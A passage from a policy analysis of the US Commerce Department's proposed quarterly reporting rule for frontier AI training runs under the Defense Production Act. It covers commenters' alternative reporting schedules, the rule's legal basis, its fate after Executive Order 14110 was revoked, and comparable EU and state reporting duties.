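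Several commenters identified this weakness. Chaudhry wrote that developments important to national defense might occur within days, between two reports. IAPS warned that quarterly reporting might miss rapid breakthroughs. MIRI added that improvements made after pre-training can increase a model's abilities, and possibly its risks, much faster than a large training run does. Such an improvement may use too few operations to count as an applicable activity. BIS would then have learned of it only if the company had to notify BIS of something else and BIS asked a question that covered the improvement.

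Changes of plan would have caused a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January. If the run was above the proposed rule's threshold, Anthropic would presumably have declared it by 15 October. The next report would have been due on 15 January, about when the postponed run was to begin. BIS might have spent much of the time between those dates preparing for a run that had not started, unless it asked or saw news of the delay.

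How much these delays matter depends on what BIS wanted to know. It needed little more than the notifications to count the companies planning large models, and most plans for expensive runs are firm early enough to appear in them. It could also have examined the security of many runs while they were underway, especially if it sent its questions promptly. The calendar was least suited to warning officials about a dangerous ability, because a company may discover one at any time and can now release the model within days or weeks of testing it.

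## Other reporting schedules proposed in the public comments

In the Federal Register (2024), BIS invited comments on how often companies should notify it and on "alternatives for achieving timely reporting". Trade groups said that quarterly reports were too frequent. AI safety groups generally accepted the quarterly schedule, but most also wanted BIS to learn of important developments sooner.

The proposals involve two kinds of reporting. Fixed-date reporting requires a company to report on set dates, whether or not anything has happened. Event-triggered reporting requires it to report within a set time after an event, such as approving a very large training run or discovering a dangerous ability. BIS proposed fixed-date reporting. A large training run or cluster would have brought a company under the rule but would not have determined when it had to report.

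### Proposals for fewer reports

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) recommended annual reports because it thought BIS had not justified quarterly ones. After surveying its members, it concluded that BIS had underestimated the work needed to prepare a report. A report would need contributions from the people who run the computing infrastructure, develop the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, and from the lawyers who advise each group.

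CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* proposed semiannual or annual reports and asked that companies get 60 days, instead of 30, to answer BIS's questions. The trade group argued that quarterly reports would also burden BIS, because its staff would have to review large amounts of information quickly. It wanted a company with no new developments to be able to affirm that a model or cluster was still in operation, without reporting on it again in detail. SIIA (2024) also preferred a semiannual or annual schedule, which it said would let companies concentrate on innovation.

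Anthropic, a leading developer, also asked for semiannual reports, according to Bullock, as well as more time to answer questions. He mentioned no request about timing from OpenAI, but he described only some of the company's requests. He found that none of the leading developers that commented objected to regular mandatory reporting itself.

### Proposals for faster reports

The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule. It argued that vigilant oversight was needed because developers were planning models that could pose catastrophic risks to national security while hard safety problems remained unsolved.

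Encode Justice, a youth movement, wrote in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that a quarterly survey "should be adequate" in general. But it also wanted BIS to be able to ask for information in the two weeks before or after a large training run and in the two weeks before a model's public release. It gave the example of a developer that allowed its safety team nine days to test a model. After the release, the team reviewed the model further and judged it unsafe. Encode Justice calculated that BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months. IAPS also wanted BIS to request reports between the quarterly dates.

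BIS could already send a mandatory survey at any time, so these two proposals would have added little to its powers, though they would have made such requests more predictable. BIS would still have had to know that a training run or release was coming before it could ask about it.

Three other groups wanted companies to report without waiting for a request:

- MIRI wanted prompt reports of significant, unanticipated developments and of departures from declared plans. For example, a company that unexpectedly decided on a run above the threshold, and had not included it in its last report, might have one business week to notify BIS.
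- Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, wanted companies to report "unforeseen system behaviors" within a week of discovering them and again in the next quarterly report. He defined these as dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably expect to result from the company's planned activities.
- Palisade Research proposed a limit of five days for reporting any major improvement in capabilities with imminent implications for national defense.

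### Matching the interval to the length of a run

MIRI called the quarterly schedule "generally appropriate" but suggested adjusting the interval between reports in proportion to the typical length of a large training run. It said BIS should track that length and how well companies predict their own plans.

The formulas for late decisions show why this is sensible. If notification dates are I days apart instead of 91, and a company decides on a run of d days L days before it starts, the chance that the run ends before BIS receives any notice is 1 − (L + d)/I, or zero if that is negative. The chance is therefore zero whenever the interval is no longer than the run, however late the company decides. A typical frontier run lasts about a quarter, so BIS's schedule already came close to meeting this condition.

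For shorter training runs, more frequent notifications alone would not get BIS answers before training ends. Suppose runs typically last 30 days, BIS requires notifications every 30 days, and a company decides on its run two weeks before starting. BIS would always learn of the run before it ends. But if BIS takes two weeks to send its questions and the company takes 30 days to answer, the answers arrive 44 days after the notification. The run ends at most 44 days after the notification, so the answers never arrive before training ends. To get them in time, BIS would also have to prepare its questions faster and give companies less time to reply.

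If typical training runs grew to 180 days, a strictly proportional schedule would require reports only about twice a year, even though developers can improve a model much faster than that after pre-training. MIRI recognized that run length might stop being the best basis for setting the reporting interval. It expected shorter intervals to become necessary as AI began to speed up AI research and as models gained more from computing power during use.

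MIRI wrote that "any reduction in the reporting frequency below six months" would make the schedule insufficient. This could mean that companies should report at least every six months, which would rule out the Chamber's annual schedule but not a semiannual one. MIRI may instead have been defending the six-month look-ahead.

### Two runs under different schedules

The table covers the same two example runs, which both start on 1 May. A company approves one on 20 April and finishes it on 30 June. It approves the other in February, assumed here to be on the 28th, and finishes it on 30 July. The table assumes that BIS sends questions two weeks after each notice, including MIRI's prompt notices, and that companies must report recently finished runs. CCIA did not say which months a semiannual schedule should use, so the table includes both possible pairs of BIS's dates. It uses 15 January for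 the Chamber's annual report.

| Schedule | April approval: first notice | April approval: answers due | February approval: first notice | February approval: answers due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS: quarterly, 30 days to answer | 15 July | 28 August | 15 April | 29 May |
| CCIA: April and October, 60 days to answer | 15 October | 28 December | 15 April | 28 June |
| CCIA: January and July, 60 days to answer | 15 July | 27 September | 15 July | 27 September |
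| Chamber: annual, 30 days to answer | 15 January | 28 February | 15 January | 28 February |
| MIRI: quarterly, plus notice within a week of an unexpected decision | 27 April | 10 June | 7 March | 20 April |

Under the April and October schedule, the run approved in April would have been over for 107 days when BIS first heard of it, and BIS would not get answers until almost six months after the run ended. The January and July schedule works better for that run but worse for the one approved in February, which would be 75 days old before BIS heard of it. With an annual report in January, both runs would have been over for more than five months when BIS heard of them.

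MIRI's prompt notice would reach BIS four days before the first run started, and the answers would be due 20 days before that run ended. For the run approved in February, BIS would have answers before training began. A company might argue that the February decision was not unexpected because it had been discussing the run for months. BIS would then learn of the run on 15 April, as under its own proposal.

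Results from tests of the finished model can be due sooner under a less frequent schedule. Suppose the company finishes testing the February run's model in mid-September and releases it on 30 September. Under BIS's schedule, the results are due on 28 November. Under CCIA's January and July schedule, they are due on 27 September, three days before the release, because the longer deadline falls after the tests. With April and October dates, they would be due on 28 December. A more frequent schedule usually brings results sooner, but in any one case much depends on where the dates fall.

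The proposals from Chaudhry and Palisade would get information to BIS sooner only if testers find an unexpected and dangerous ability in a model. If they find one in the February run's model on 10 August, the company would have to report it by 15 August under Palisade's proposal and by 17 August under Chaudhry's. Both deadlines fall before a release on 20 August, while the quarterly answers are due eight days after it. If testers find one on 10 June, during the run approved in April, BIS would probably first learn of the run from the prompt report.

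Encode Justice's approach fails for the run approved in April, because the two-week period following training is over on 14 July, the day before the company has to notify BIS that the run exists. For the other run, if BIS knew the release date of 20 August, it could ask about test results two weeks earlier, on 6 August. But the company would have 30 days to answer, so it could reply as late as 5 September, after the release. Encode Justice did not propose a shorter deadline for these requests.

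### What happens to the six-month look-ahead

Under any reporting schedule, BIS could get little notice of training runs that companies decide on late. A semiannual schedule would also give BIS less notice of runs planned long in advance.

Under BIS's proposal, the periods covered by successive notifications overlap by three months. With semiannual notifications on 15 April and 15 October, the first period ends just as the second begins.

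If a company has planned a run for a year and will start it on 20 October, a semiannual schedule gives BIS only five days' notice. The run falls just outside the period covered by the April report, so the company doesn't have to declare it until 15 October. Under the quarterly schedule, it would have had to declare the run on 15 July. In general, if reports cover the next H months and are due every I months, BIS learns of a long-planned run between H − I and H months before it starts, which is three to six months for quarterly reports and zero to six for semiannual ones.

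For annual reports, H − I is −6 months, so a run could start up to six months before BIS learned of it. If companies reported every 15 January, a 90-day run starting on 20 July would end on 18 October, and BIS might not learn of it until the following January, even if the company had chosen the start date two years earlier.

Overlap also lets BIS see each plan twice, so a company that has postponed or enlarged a run can correct its earlier notification before the run begins. BIS could have kept three months of overlap under a semiannual schedule by extending the forecast from six months to nine. But the longer forecast would be less reliable, and MIRI already considered the six-month forecast difficult.

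### Burden and delay

This table uses the same formulas and assumptions to make a more general comparison. It covers a 90-day run, and its columns compare decisions made 14 and 60 days before the run starts.

| Schedule and time to answer | Ends before any notice: 14 days | Ends before any notice: 60 days | Ends before answers are due: 14 days | Ends before answers are due: 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
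| Quarterly, 30 days | 0% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Quarterly, 60 days | 0% | 0% | 67% | 16% |
| Semiannual, 30 days | 43% | 18% | 67% | 42% |
| Semiannual, 60 days | 43% | 18% | 84% | 58% |
| Annual, 30 days | 72% | 59% | 84% | 71% |

CCIA asked BIS to double the time to answer and halve the number of reports. For decisions made two weeks ahead, the two changes would delay the answers BIS receives by about the same amount. If BIS had wanted to grant one request, the longer deadline would have been safer, because it would not affect the first notice and would do less harm when companies decide earlier.

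The savings from fewer reports look small next to the cost of a frontier run. If quarterly reporting takes each company 333 hours a year at $200 an hour, semiannual reports would save a company at most $33,000 a year and annual reports $50,000. The savings would probably be smaller, since each report would cover a longer period. Even if the workload were ten times as high, they would be below 1% of the estimated $70 million computing cost of a run at the threshold.

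The burden includes time as well as money. The Chamber pointed out that reports would occupy many technical experts, and some of them might also be the people who test a model before release. A longer deadline would help them more than a small budget would.

CCIA's proposal for simple affirmations would have reduced the reporting work without delaying the first notice. BIS had already described something similar in the preamble to its proposal. Affirmations work well for a cluster that has not changed but less well for a training run, during which a company may revise its security or obtain new test results every few weeks. BIS would therefore have had to define which developments required a full report.

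BIS could also have combined the two camps' proposals. If companies reported semiannually and also gave the prompt notice MIRI proposed, BIS would learn about both example runs earlier than under quarterly reporting alone, with half as many scheduled reports. But it would receive routine updates on security and testing less often.

### What an event trigger needs in order to work

A company has to be able to tell when an event that triggers a report has occurred. Approval of a training run above 10²⁶ operations is a fairly good trigger because it usually leaves documents, although BIS would have had to specify whose approval counted. MIRI's broader category of "significant, unanticipated developments" is much harder to apply. For example, a one-week delay in a declared run is a departure from the plan, but BIS would have little need for an urgent report about it.

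Chaudhry's trigger depends on what the company expected, so a developer that trains a model to find software vulnerabilities can argue that it foresaw the resulting ability, however dangerous. Palisade's wording covers that case, but the company would have to judge whether an improvement was "major" and its implications "imminent". The capability forecasts that Palisade requested could have given Chaudhry's proposal a baseline, since an ability that appeared a year ahead of the forecast would clearly be unforeseen. A company could avoid the reporting duty by predicting every ability early, but BIS would then have those predictions in writing.

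A public release is a clearer event because the company chooses the date, knows it in advance and cannot hide it afterward. Encode Justice gives the example of a developer whose safety team had only nine days for testing. If developers had to send their test results two weeks before a release, that developer would have had none to send, but BIS would at least have learned that testing had not begun.

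Prompt reporting also requires somebody at the company to notice the event. None of these proposals for prompt reports included a duty to test, and a company that doesn't test for a dangerous ability may not discover it. In Encode Justice's example, the safety team reached its conclusion only after the release, so a deadline counted from discovery would have started too late. The date of discovery can also be unclear. An automated test may produce an alarming score on Monday, a researcher may read it on Thursday, and managers may accept the result two weeks later. Chaudhry thought a direct channel for employees could provide early warning when a company's own procedures were slow.

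If a company that already reports to BIS misses a quarterly date, BIS can see that a report is missing. With an event trigger, BIS can't tell whether a company that files nothing had nothing to report, failed to notice the event or is hiding it. This is a strong reason to keep regular reports alongside prompt ones. Chaudhry's requirement to repeat each discovery in the next quarterly report would also have helped BIS find late reports, because it could have compared the quarterly report with the prompt one.

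Finally, BIS needs someone who can read and understand a prompt report within days. The report would also have to describe the discovery itself. If it only started the usual procedure, the company would take up to seven days to send it, BIS would take 14 days to write questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The answers could take 51 days from the discovery, slightly longer than the average wait of about 45 days for the next quarterly answers.

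CCIA and SIIA's concern about the volume of information also applies to these reports. A vague trigger would encourage cautious companies to report every minor surprise, and BIS's staff might overlook a serious one. The Center for AI Policy wrote that the rule's success would depend on sufficient resources and on communication between departments. It suggested that BIS meet regularly with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to learn which developments mattered to the military.

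## The legal basis and what happened after the order was revoked

Every schedule that commenters proposed depended on BIS having the authority to require regular reports. A federal agency may regulate only where Congress has given it the power, and in 2024 no federal statute dealt specifically with frontier training runs. BIS therefore relied on section 705 of the DPA, which it had mostly used for occasional industry surveys. Critics thought BIS was reading the statute too broadly. No court decided the question, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

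### BIS's legal argument

The argument BIS made in the Federal Register can be set out in four premises:

1. Section 705 lets the President collect information that is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the DPA, including for industry studies.
2. Congress defined "national defense" broadly.
3. Frontier models affect how well American industry can support the national defense.
4. Regular reports are a permitted way of collecting the information.

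President Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and the department passed it on to BIS. Commerce already had the power when Biden's order directed the department to use it for AI.

The statute's wording supports BIS's power to collect information. Congress let the President decide what information is necessary or appropriate, and expressly mentioned reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony.

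The definition of national defense also supports BIS's case. BIS quoted the part that covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) quotes a second sentence of the definition, which adds emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Quoting it would have strengthened BIS's case, because a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities is a threat to power grids and communication networks.

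BIS connected frontier models with defense by pointing to their use in weapons, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. It also cited a passage of the DPA that links the international competitiveness of American industry to its ability to support the national defense. On that view, it would be a defense problem, even in peacetime, if American defense companies adopted AI more slowly than their foreign rivals.

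BIS said the least about why the reports should continue indefinitely. It argued that officials needed current information, which is a reason to want regular reports but doesn't show that Congress authorized them.

### Does the DPA require an emergency?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal. It called the rule an inappropriate use of emergency powers, because Congress had passed the DPA during the Korean War and AI was not an emergency. It also objected that companies would have to report indefinitely and that their proprietary information would be at risk. It wanted the government and companies to cooperate voluntarily instead.

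Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought this was a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one. The DPA does not limit information gathering to emergencies. Bullock and colleagues argued in their earlier paper that section 705 requires, at most, that the information be relevant to national defense as the statute defines it. The DPA's section on securing critical components and technology refers to defense requirements "during peacetime" as well as in national emergencies.

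A recent bill supports their reading. Title I of the DPA lets the President make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would allow this only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Current law has no such condition, even though ordering a company to rearrange its production is much more intrusive than asking it questions.

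Bullock also pointed out that presidents of both parties had used the DPA for purposes other than military production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. These examples show that the statute reaches beyond the military, but they involved other DPA powers, so they are little help in determining the limits of section 705.

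Other critics argued that the DPA was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues replied that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding the parts. They cited a 2018 BIS study of suppliers for the C-17 military transport aircraft, which devoted more than ten pages to spending on physical security and cybersecurity. BIS could also have answered that the proposed rule did not restrict anything, since a company could train and release any model as long as it reported.

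### Did the reports serve the purposes of the DPA?

Mehra (2025) made a more detailed objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra, then a law student, accepted that section 705 was worded broadly enough to give the President significant discretion over reporting by AI developers. But the information must help him administer the DPA, and she read the DPA as a law for securing supplies of goods the country needs for its defense.

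She based her argument partly on past uses of the DPA. Presidents had used it to expand mining for the defense stockpile, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and obtain vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, all of which involved tangible needs. She wrote that AI, by contrast, was not in short supply and that the market had produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden's order. She also thought Trump had exceeded the statute when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open.

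The government may need to survey companies to find out whether a shortage is coming, so the lack of one now is a weak objection to a survey. Congress expressly included studies of industrial capabilities in section 705, and BIS wanted to know whether defense companies would be able to get suitable models.

Mehra also argued that Biden had based his demands on fraud, bias, lost jobs and other social harms with no clear connection to defense. This argument is stronger against the order than against the proposed rule. The passages she quoted come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, which BIS did not rely on in its notice. Nearly all the reasons in the notice concern military equipment, cyberattacks, foreign adversaries and the defense industry. A court reviewing a final rule would have looked mainly at the reasons BIS gave for it.

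Her suspicion that the information was meant mainly for future regulation was better founded. Mayer Brown had expected BIS to use the reports to design licensing controls, and Bullock, who supported the rule, called it "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models". The reports could have served both defense and regulation, and a court might well have accepted that. But the more BIS used the answers to plan general AI regulation, the easier it would have been to argue that defense was a pretext. Limiting how BIS used the information, as OpenAI requested, would have reduced this risk.

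### Which questions would have been easiest to defend

Mehra proposed a test for AI orders under the DPA. To be lawful, an order would need a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. She took the idea of a required connection, or "nexus", from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Clinton had issued under a different statute. That statute also gave the President broad discretion, but the court still asked whether the order served the statute's purposes.

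Some of BIS's questions would probably have passed Mehra's test. Questions about how companies protect model weights concern a specific threat, because stolen weights could give a foreign military an advanced American model. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to the President if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Test results showing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also concern identifiable threats. BIS would have had the most trouble justifying the catch-all topic, which included any other information about the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models.

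Mehra would have let the President require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter adversaries' use of AI, for example in cyberattacks on defense networks. That goes further than the proposed rule, which did not require any tests. She and BIS therefore disagreed more about which demands on AI developers helped national defense than about whether the government could make them. She thought computing thresholds and burdensome disclosures weakened national defense by slowing American companies down.

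She also raised the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts hesitate to conclude that Congress has given an agency a power of extraordinary economic or political significance unless it did so clearly. The Supreme Court explained the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about power plant emissions. Mehra had no figures for the cost of Biden's order but thought the cost might be significant. She cited the 694 AI bills that legislators in 45 states had introduced in 2024 as a sign of political importance.

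The economic argument that the proposed rule raises a major question looks weak. BIS estimated that the rule would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, or $1 million at $200 an hour. Even ten times that amount would be far below what is usually at stake in major questions cases. Mehra also counted the cost of delayed products, but the rule did not let BIS hold up a release. The political argument is stronger, though a duty to answer questions is a much smaller step than a licensing system.

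### Were standing reports allowed?

The history of section 705 is the best argument against the rule. BIS had typically used this power to study an industry for a limited period and then produce a long assessment, as it did for AI in 1994 and for the supply chains for information and communications technology, in an assessment completed in February 2022. Bullock and colleagues acknowledged that an indefinite duty to report was unusual by comparison.

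President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992 but remarked that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives" of people who own and work in American businesses. His remark did not bind later presidents, and BIS has conducted many peacetime surveys since. In 2021, the former federal judge James Baker predicted that using section 705 to question AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy", though he considered the section clearly written and the authority it gave strong.

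Bullock's main reply was that nothing in the DPA prevents a survey from being continuous. That alone doesn't show that the DPA permits one, but its wording offers some support. Congress let the President require both "reports" and "the keeping of such records", and a duty to keep records continues over time.

An official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before using section 705. That is easier for a study with a list of questions and an end date than for permanent reporting on topics BIS could change each quarter. BIS could have made the rule legally safer by giving it an expiry date or defining a new inquiry each year.

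On balance, BIS had the better argument that it had the power to question frontier developers. Its case was weaker on how long it could require reports and how much it could ask about.

Bullock doubted the dispute would reach a court. A lawsuit would probably have to come from a company the rule covered, and he had found no objection in principle from the leading developers. In October 2024, he expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course.

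### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told his advisers on science and technology, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and identify any action that might conflict with his policy of maintaining American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, where appropriate and lawful.

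The January survey and the proposed rule were both actions under Biden's order, so the review covered both. The reviewers' conclusions about them are not publicly known.

The revocation ended Commerce's duty to collect the reports but left most of the legal machinery in place:

| Element | Status after 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Biden's instruction to require reports | Revoked |
| The order's interim thresholds, and the instruction to update them | Revoked |
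| Section 705 of the DPA | In force, except during a lapse in late 2025 |
| The delegation to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 | In force |
| BIS's existing survey regulations | In force |
| Proposed section 702.7 | Never in force |

In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described agency heads as acting under Executive Order 13603. BIS therefore kept the power to ask AI developers the same questions, but was no longer under an order to do so.

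BIS could in principle have finished the rule without Biden's order. It had written the thresholds and the definition of a dual-use foundation model into the proposed text, so revoking the order did not remove them. But it had also listed the order among the rule's legal authorities and described the reports as a way of carrying out the order. BIS would have had to remove those references, rely on the DPA alone and explain why it still wanted the reports. Inviting new comments would also have been wise, since the public had commented on a rule that the President required.

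Trump's deregulation policy was a further obstacle. Executive Order 14192 requires the government to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one, according to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026).

BIS could send frontier developers an ordinary survey, which would be much simpler than completing the rule, although it would have to repeat the survey to keep the information current. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government can't penalize anyone for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid approval number from the White House budget office. BIS already had such an approval for its industry surveys and had intended to use it for the AI reports too. It still surveys other industries. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that BIS and the Department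 of War, formerly the Defense Department, would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defense.

### The rule on the regulatory agenda

The proposal still appeared in the government's published plans more than seven months after the order was revoked. Federal agencies regularly list the regulations they are working on in the Unified Agenda, and the Trump administration released its first edition, labeled Spring 2025, on 4 September 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* reproduced BIS's entries, and the reporting rule was among those at the "final rule stage".

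An agency uses that label when its next step is to publish a final rule, publish an interim final rule or "take other final action". The last option is so broad that the label does not guarantee that the agency even intends to adopt its proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025) explains that a listing means the agency expects to act within 12 months, but that it is not a binding commitment and agencies never finish some of the rules they list.

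BIS may have intended to revise the rule, or it may have carried over an old entry. Export Compliance Daily marked new entries with an asterisk but did not mark the reporting rule. Some other entries were clearly old, including one to implement international export control agreements from 2023. But BIS did not put the rule in the agenda's category for withdrawn rules or in its category for rules on which an agency expected no action within a year, so it had apparently not formally abandoned the proposal by September 2025.

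By keeping the entry, BIS did avoid needing special permission to issue the rule. Under Executive Order 14192, an agency generally can't issue a regulation that is missing from the latest agenda unless the White House budget director approves it in writing.

According to the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), the next edition covered work that Commerce expected to do between 1 November 2025 and 31 October 2026. In July 2026, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) published a one-sentence summary of BIS's entries, which mentioned copper tariffs, an export control plan for AI technology and looser export controls on drones, but not the reporting rule. A summary that short can't show that BIS had removed the rule from its list.

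Both periods ended without a final rule. There is no known notice withdrawing the proposal, although an agency can leave a proposed rule unfinished for years without withdrawing it. As of December 2026, the proposal appears dormant. It imposes no duties on anyone, and BIS has given no public sign of working on it.

### The DPA's expiry dates

The legal basis for the reports, section 705 of the DPA, was temporary. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and section 705 is not among the few exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950.

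Congress did not renew the DPA by its expiry date of 30 September 2025. Section 705 lapsed with most of the statute until November, when Congress extended the DPA to 30 January 2026. The annual defense authorization act, passed in December 2025, extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Congress extended it again in a temporary funding law that Trump signed in early September 2026, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported. The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set the new expiry date at 11 December 2026. Section 705 is therefore in force in early December 2026 but will lapse again within a week unless Congress acts.

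If BIS had adopted its proposal, companies would have owed a quarterly notification on 15 October 2025, during the DPA's lapse. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts until Congress renewed the DPA, but could continue to carry out existing ones. A standing duty to report is not a contract, so a company could have argued that this exception did not apply and that it did not have to notify BIS that day. Its next notification would have been due on 15 January 2026, six months after the July one. A 90-day frontier training run could have started and finished in between.

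The DPA Modernization Act would remove this problem for several years by extending the statute to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

It mattered a great deal that the reporting rule was only a proposal, as a comparison with another BIS rule shows. On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models. BIS issued this rule under its export control powers, not Biden's AI order, so revoking the order did not affect it.

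BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS had considered public comments. GAO, the congressional watchdog, says the rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May. The rule had become part of the Code of Federal Regulations, so BIS had to issue another rule to remove it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS said that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. On 26 February 2026, it sent the White House a final rule intended to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) wrote in mid-2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations but that BIS was not enforcing it.

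The Bureau of Industry and Security completed the formal rescission on 19 November 2026, just over 18 months after announcing it. It did so through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts the supply of overseas computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

| | Reporting rule | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
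| Published | 11 September 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Form | Proposed rule | Interim final rule |
| Main legal basis | DPA | Export control powers |
| Became part of the regulations | No | Yes |
| On the Spring 2025 agenda | Final rule stage | Rescission at final rule stage |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Unfinished | Formally rescinded |

The Spring 2025 agenda was a poor guide to what BIS would do. It listed the adoption of one rule and the removal of another at the same stage, and BIS completed neither within the following 12 months.

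If BIS had made the reporting rule final before Trump took office, revoking Biden's order would not have repealed it. Companies would have owed their next notification on 15 April 2025 unless BIS suspended the rule or announced that it would not enforce it. BIS would then have had to rescind the rule formally or defend it under the DPA. Because the Biden administration left the rule as a proposal, the Trump administration could end the project without taking any action on it.

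### The answers to the 2024 survey

The January 2024 survey is the only information collection BIS is known to have completed under section 4.2(a). Wilson Sonsini wrote in September 2024 that Commerce had already received initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers. Nothing is publicly known about what happened to those responses after the revocation. BIS may have left them unused, shared them with other agencies or used them in later work on export controls.

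The revocation itself neither made the answers public nor required BIS to destroy them, and federal law restricts how agencies dispose of their records. BIS's promise of confidentiality rested on section 705(d) of the DPA, not on Biden's order. That provision lapsed with the rest of section 705 in late 2025, but the Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal law, also forbids federal officials from disclosing confidential business information without authorization.

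The answers lost much of their value without the quarterly updates that BIS had planned. They date from more than a year before the release of Grok-3, the first model known to exceed the threshold, so most of the training runs that the rule was meant to cover could have appeared in them only as plans, if at all.

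## Reporting duties that exist in late 2026

BIS's proposed quarterly reporting requirement never took effect, but other authorities now collect some of the same information. A company that plans to offer a very large model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks, sometimes before training begins. California receives reports on risks and incidents, and New York will from January 2027. The US federal government relies mainly on what companies share voluntarily.

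### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the act presumes such capabilities once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, a tenth of BIS's threshold for a single run.

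The provider then has to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The EU had amended other parts of the act by late July 2026, but this limit still stood.

The phrase "becomes known" allows for early notice. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the act's explanatory text, explains that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance, so they can tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission told companies to estimate the total computing power before the main pre-training run.

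This schedule would have given earlier notice than BIS's calendar for the two example runs in earlier sections, assuming the company plans to offer both models in Europe and knows their size when it approves the runs. The Commission would hear about the run approved on 20 April by 4 May, while BIS would not have heard until 15 July. It would hear about the run approved on 28 February by 14 March, a month before BIS would have.

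A company might argue that it did not know how far a run would go. Even so, it could not delay its notice for long, because operations accumulate from the first day. If a run lasts d days and uses C operations at a steady rate, it passes 10²⁵ after d × 10²⁵/C days, so the notice is due no later than

d × 10²⁵/C + 14

days after the start. For a run like Grok 3's, with 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, that is day 17. For one like Llama 3.1 405B's it is day 37, and for one like GPT-4's, day 59. Only a model that barely exceeds the threshold could finish training before the deadline.

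The duty is less certain for a model that a company doesn't intend to sell. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that wants to keep a model for its own researchers, or to offer it only outside Europe, could argue that the duty doesn't apply.

The notification can be brief. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, mainly an estimate of its operations. The company may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject its arguments. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody has notified, it can designate it as having systemic risk. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

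Other duties provide more detail. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation for all general-purpose models, plus risk assessment and incident reporting for those with systemic risk. The documentation must include the number of operations and the training time. The Commission can request it and so learn how long a frontier run lasted, which the leading American developers have mostly stopped publishing. Companies must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights.

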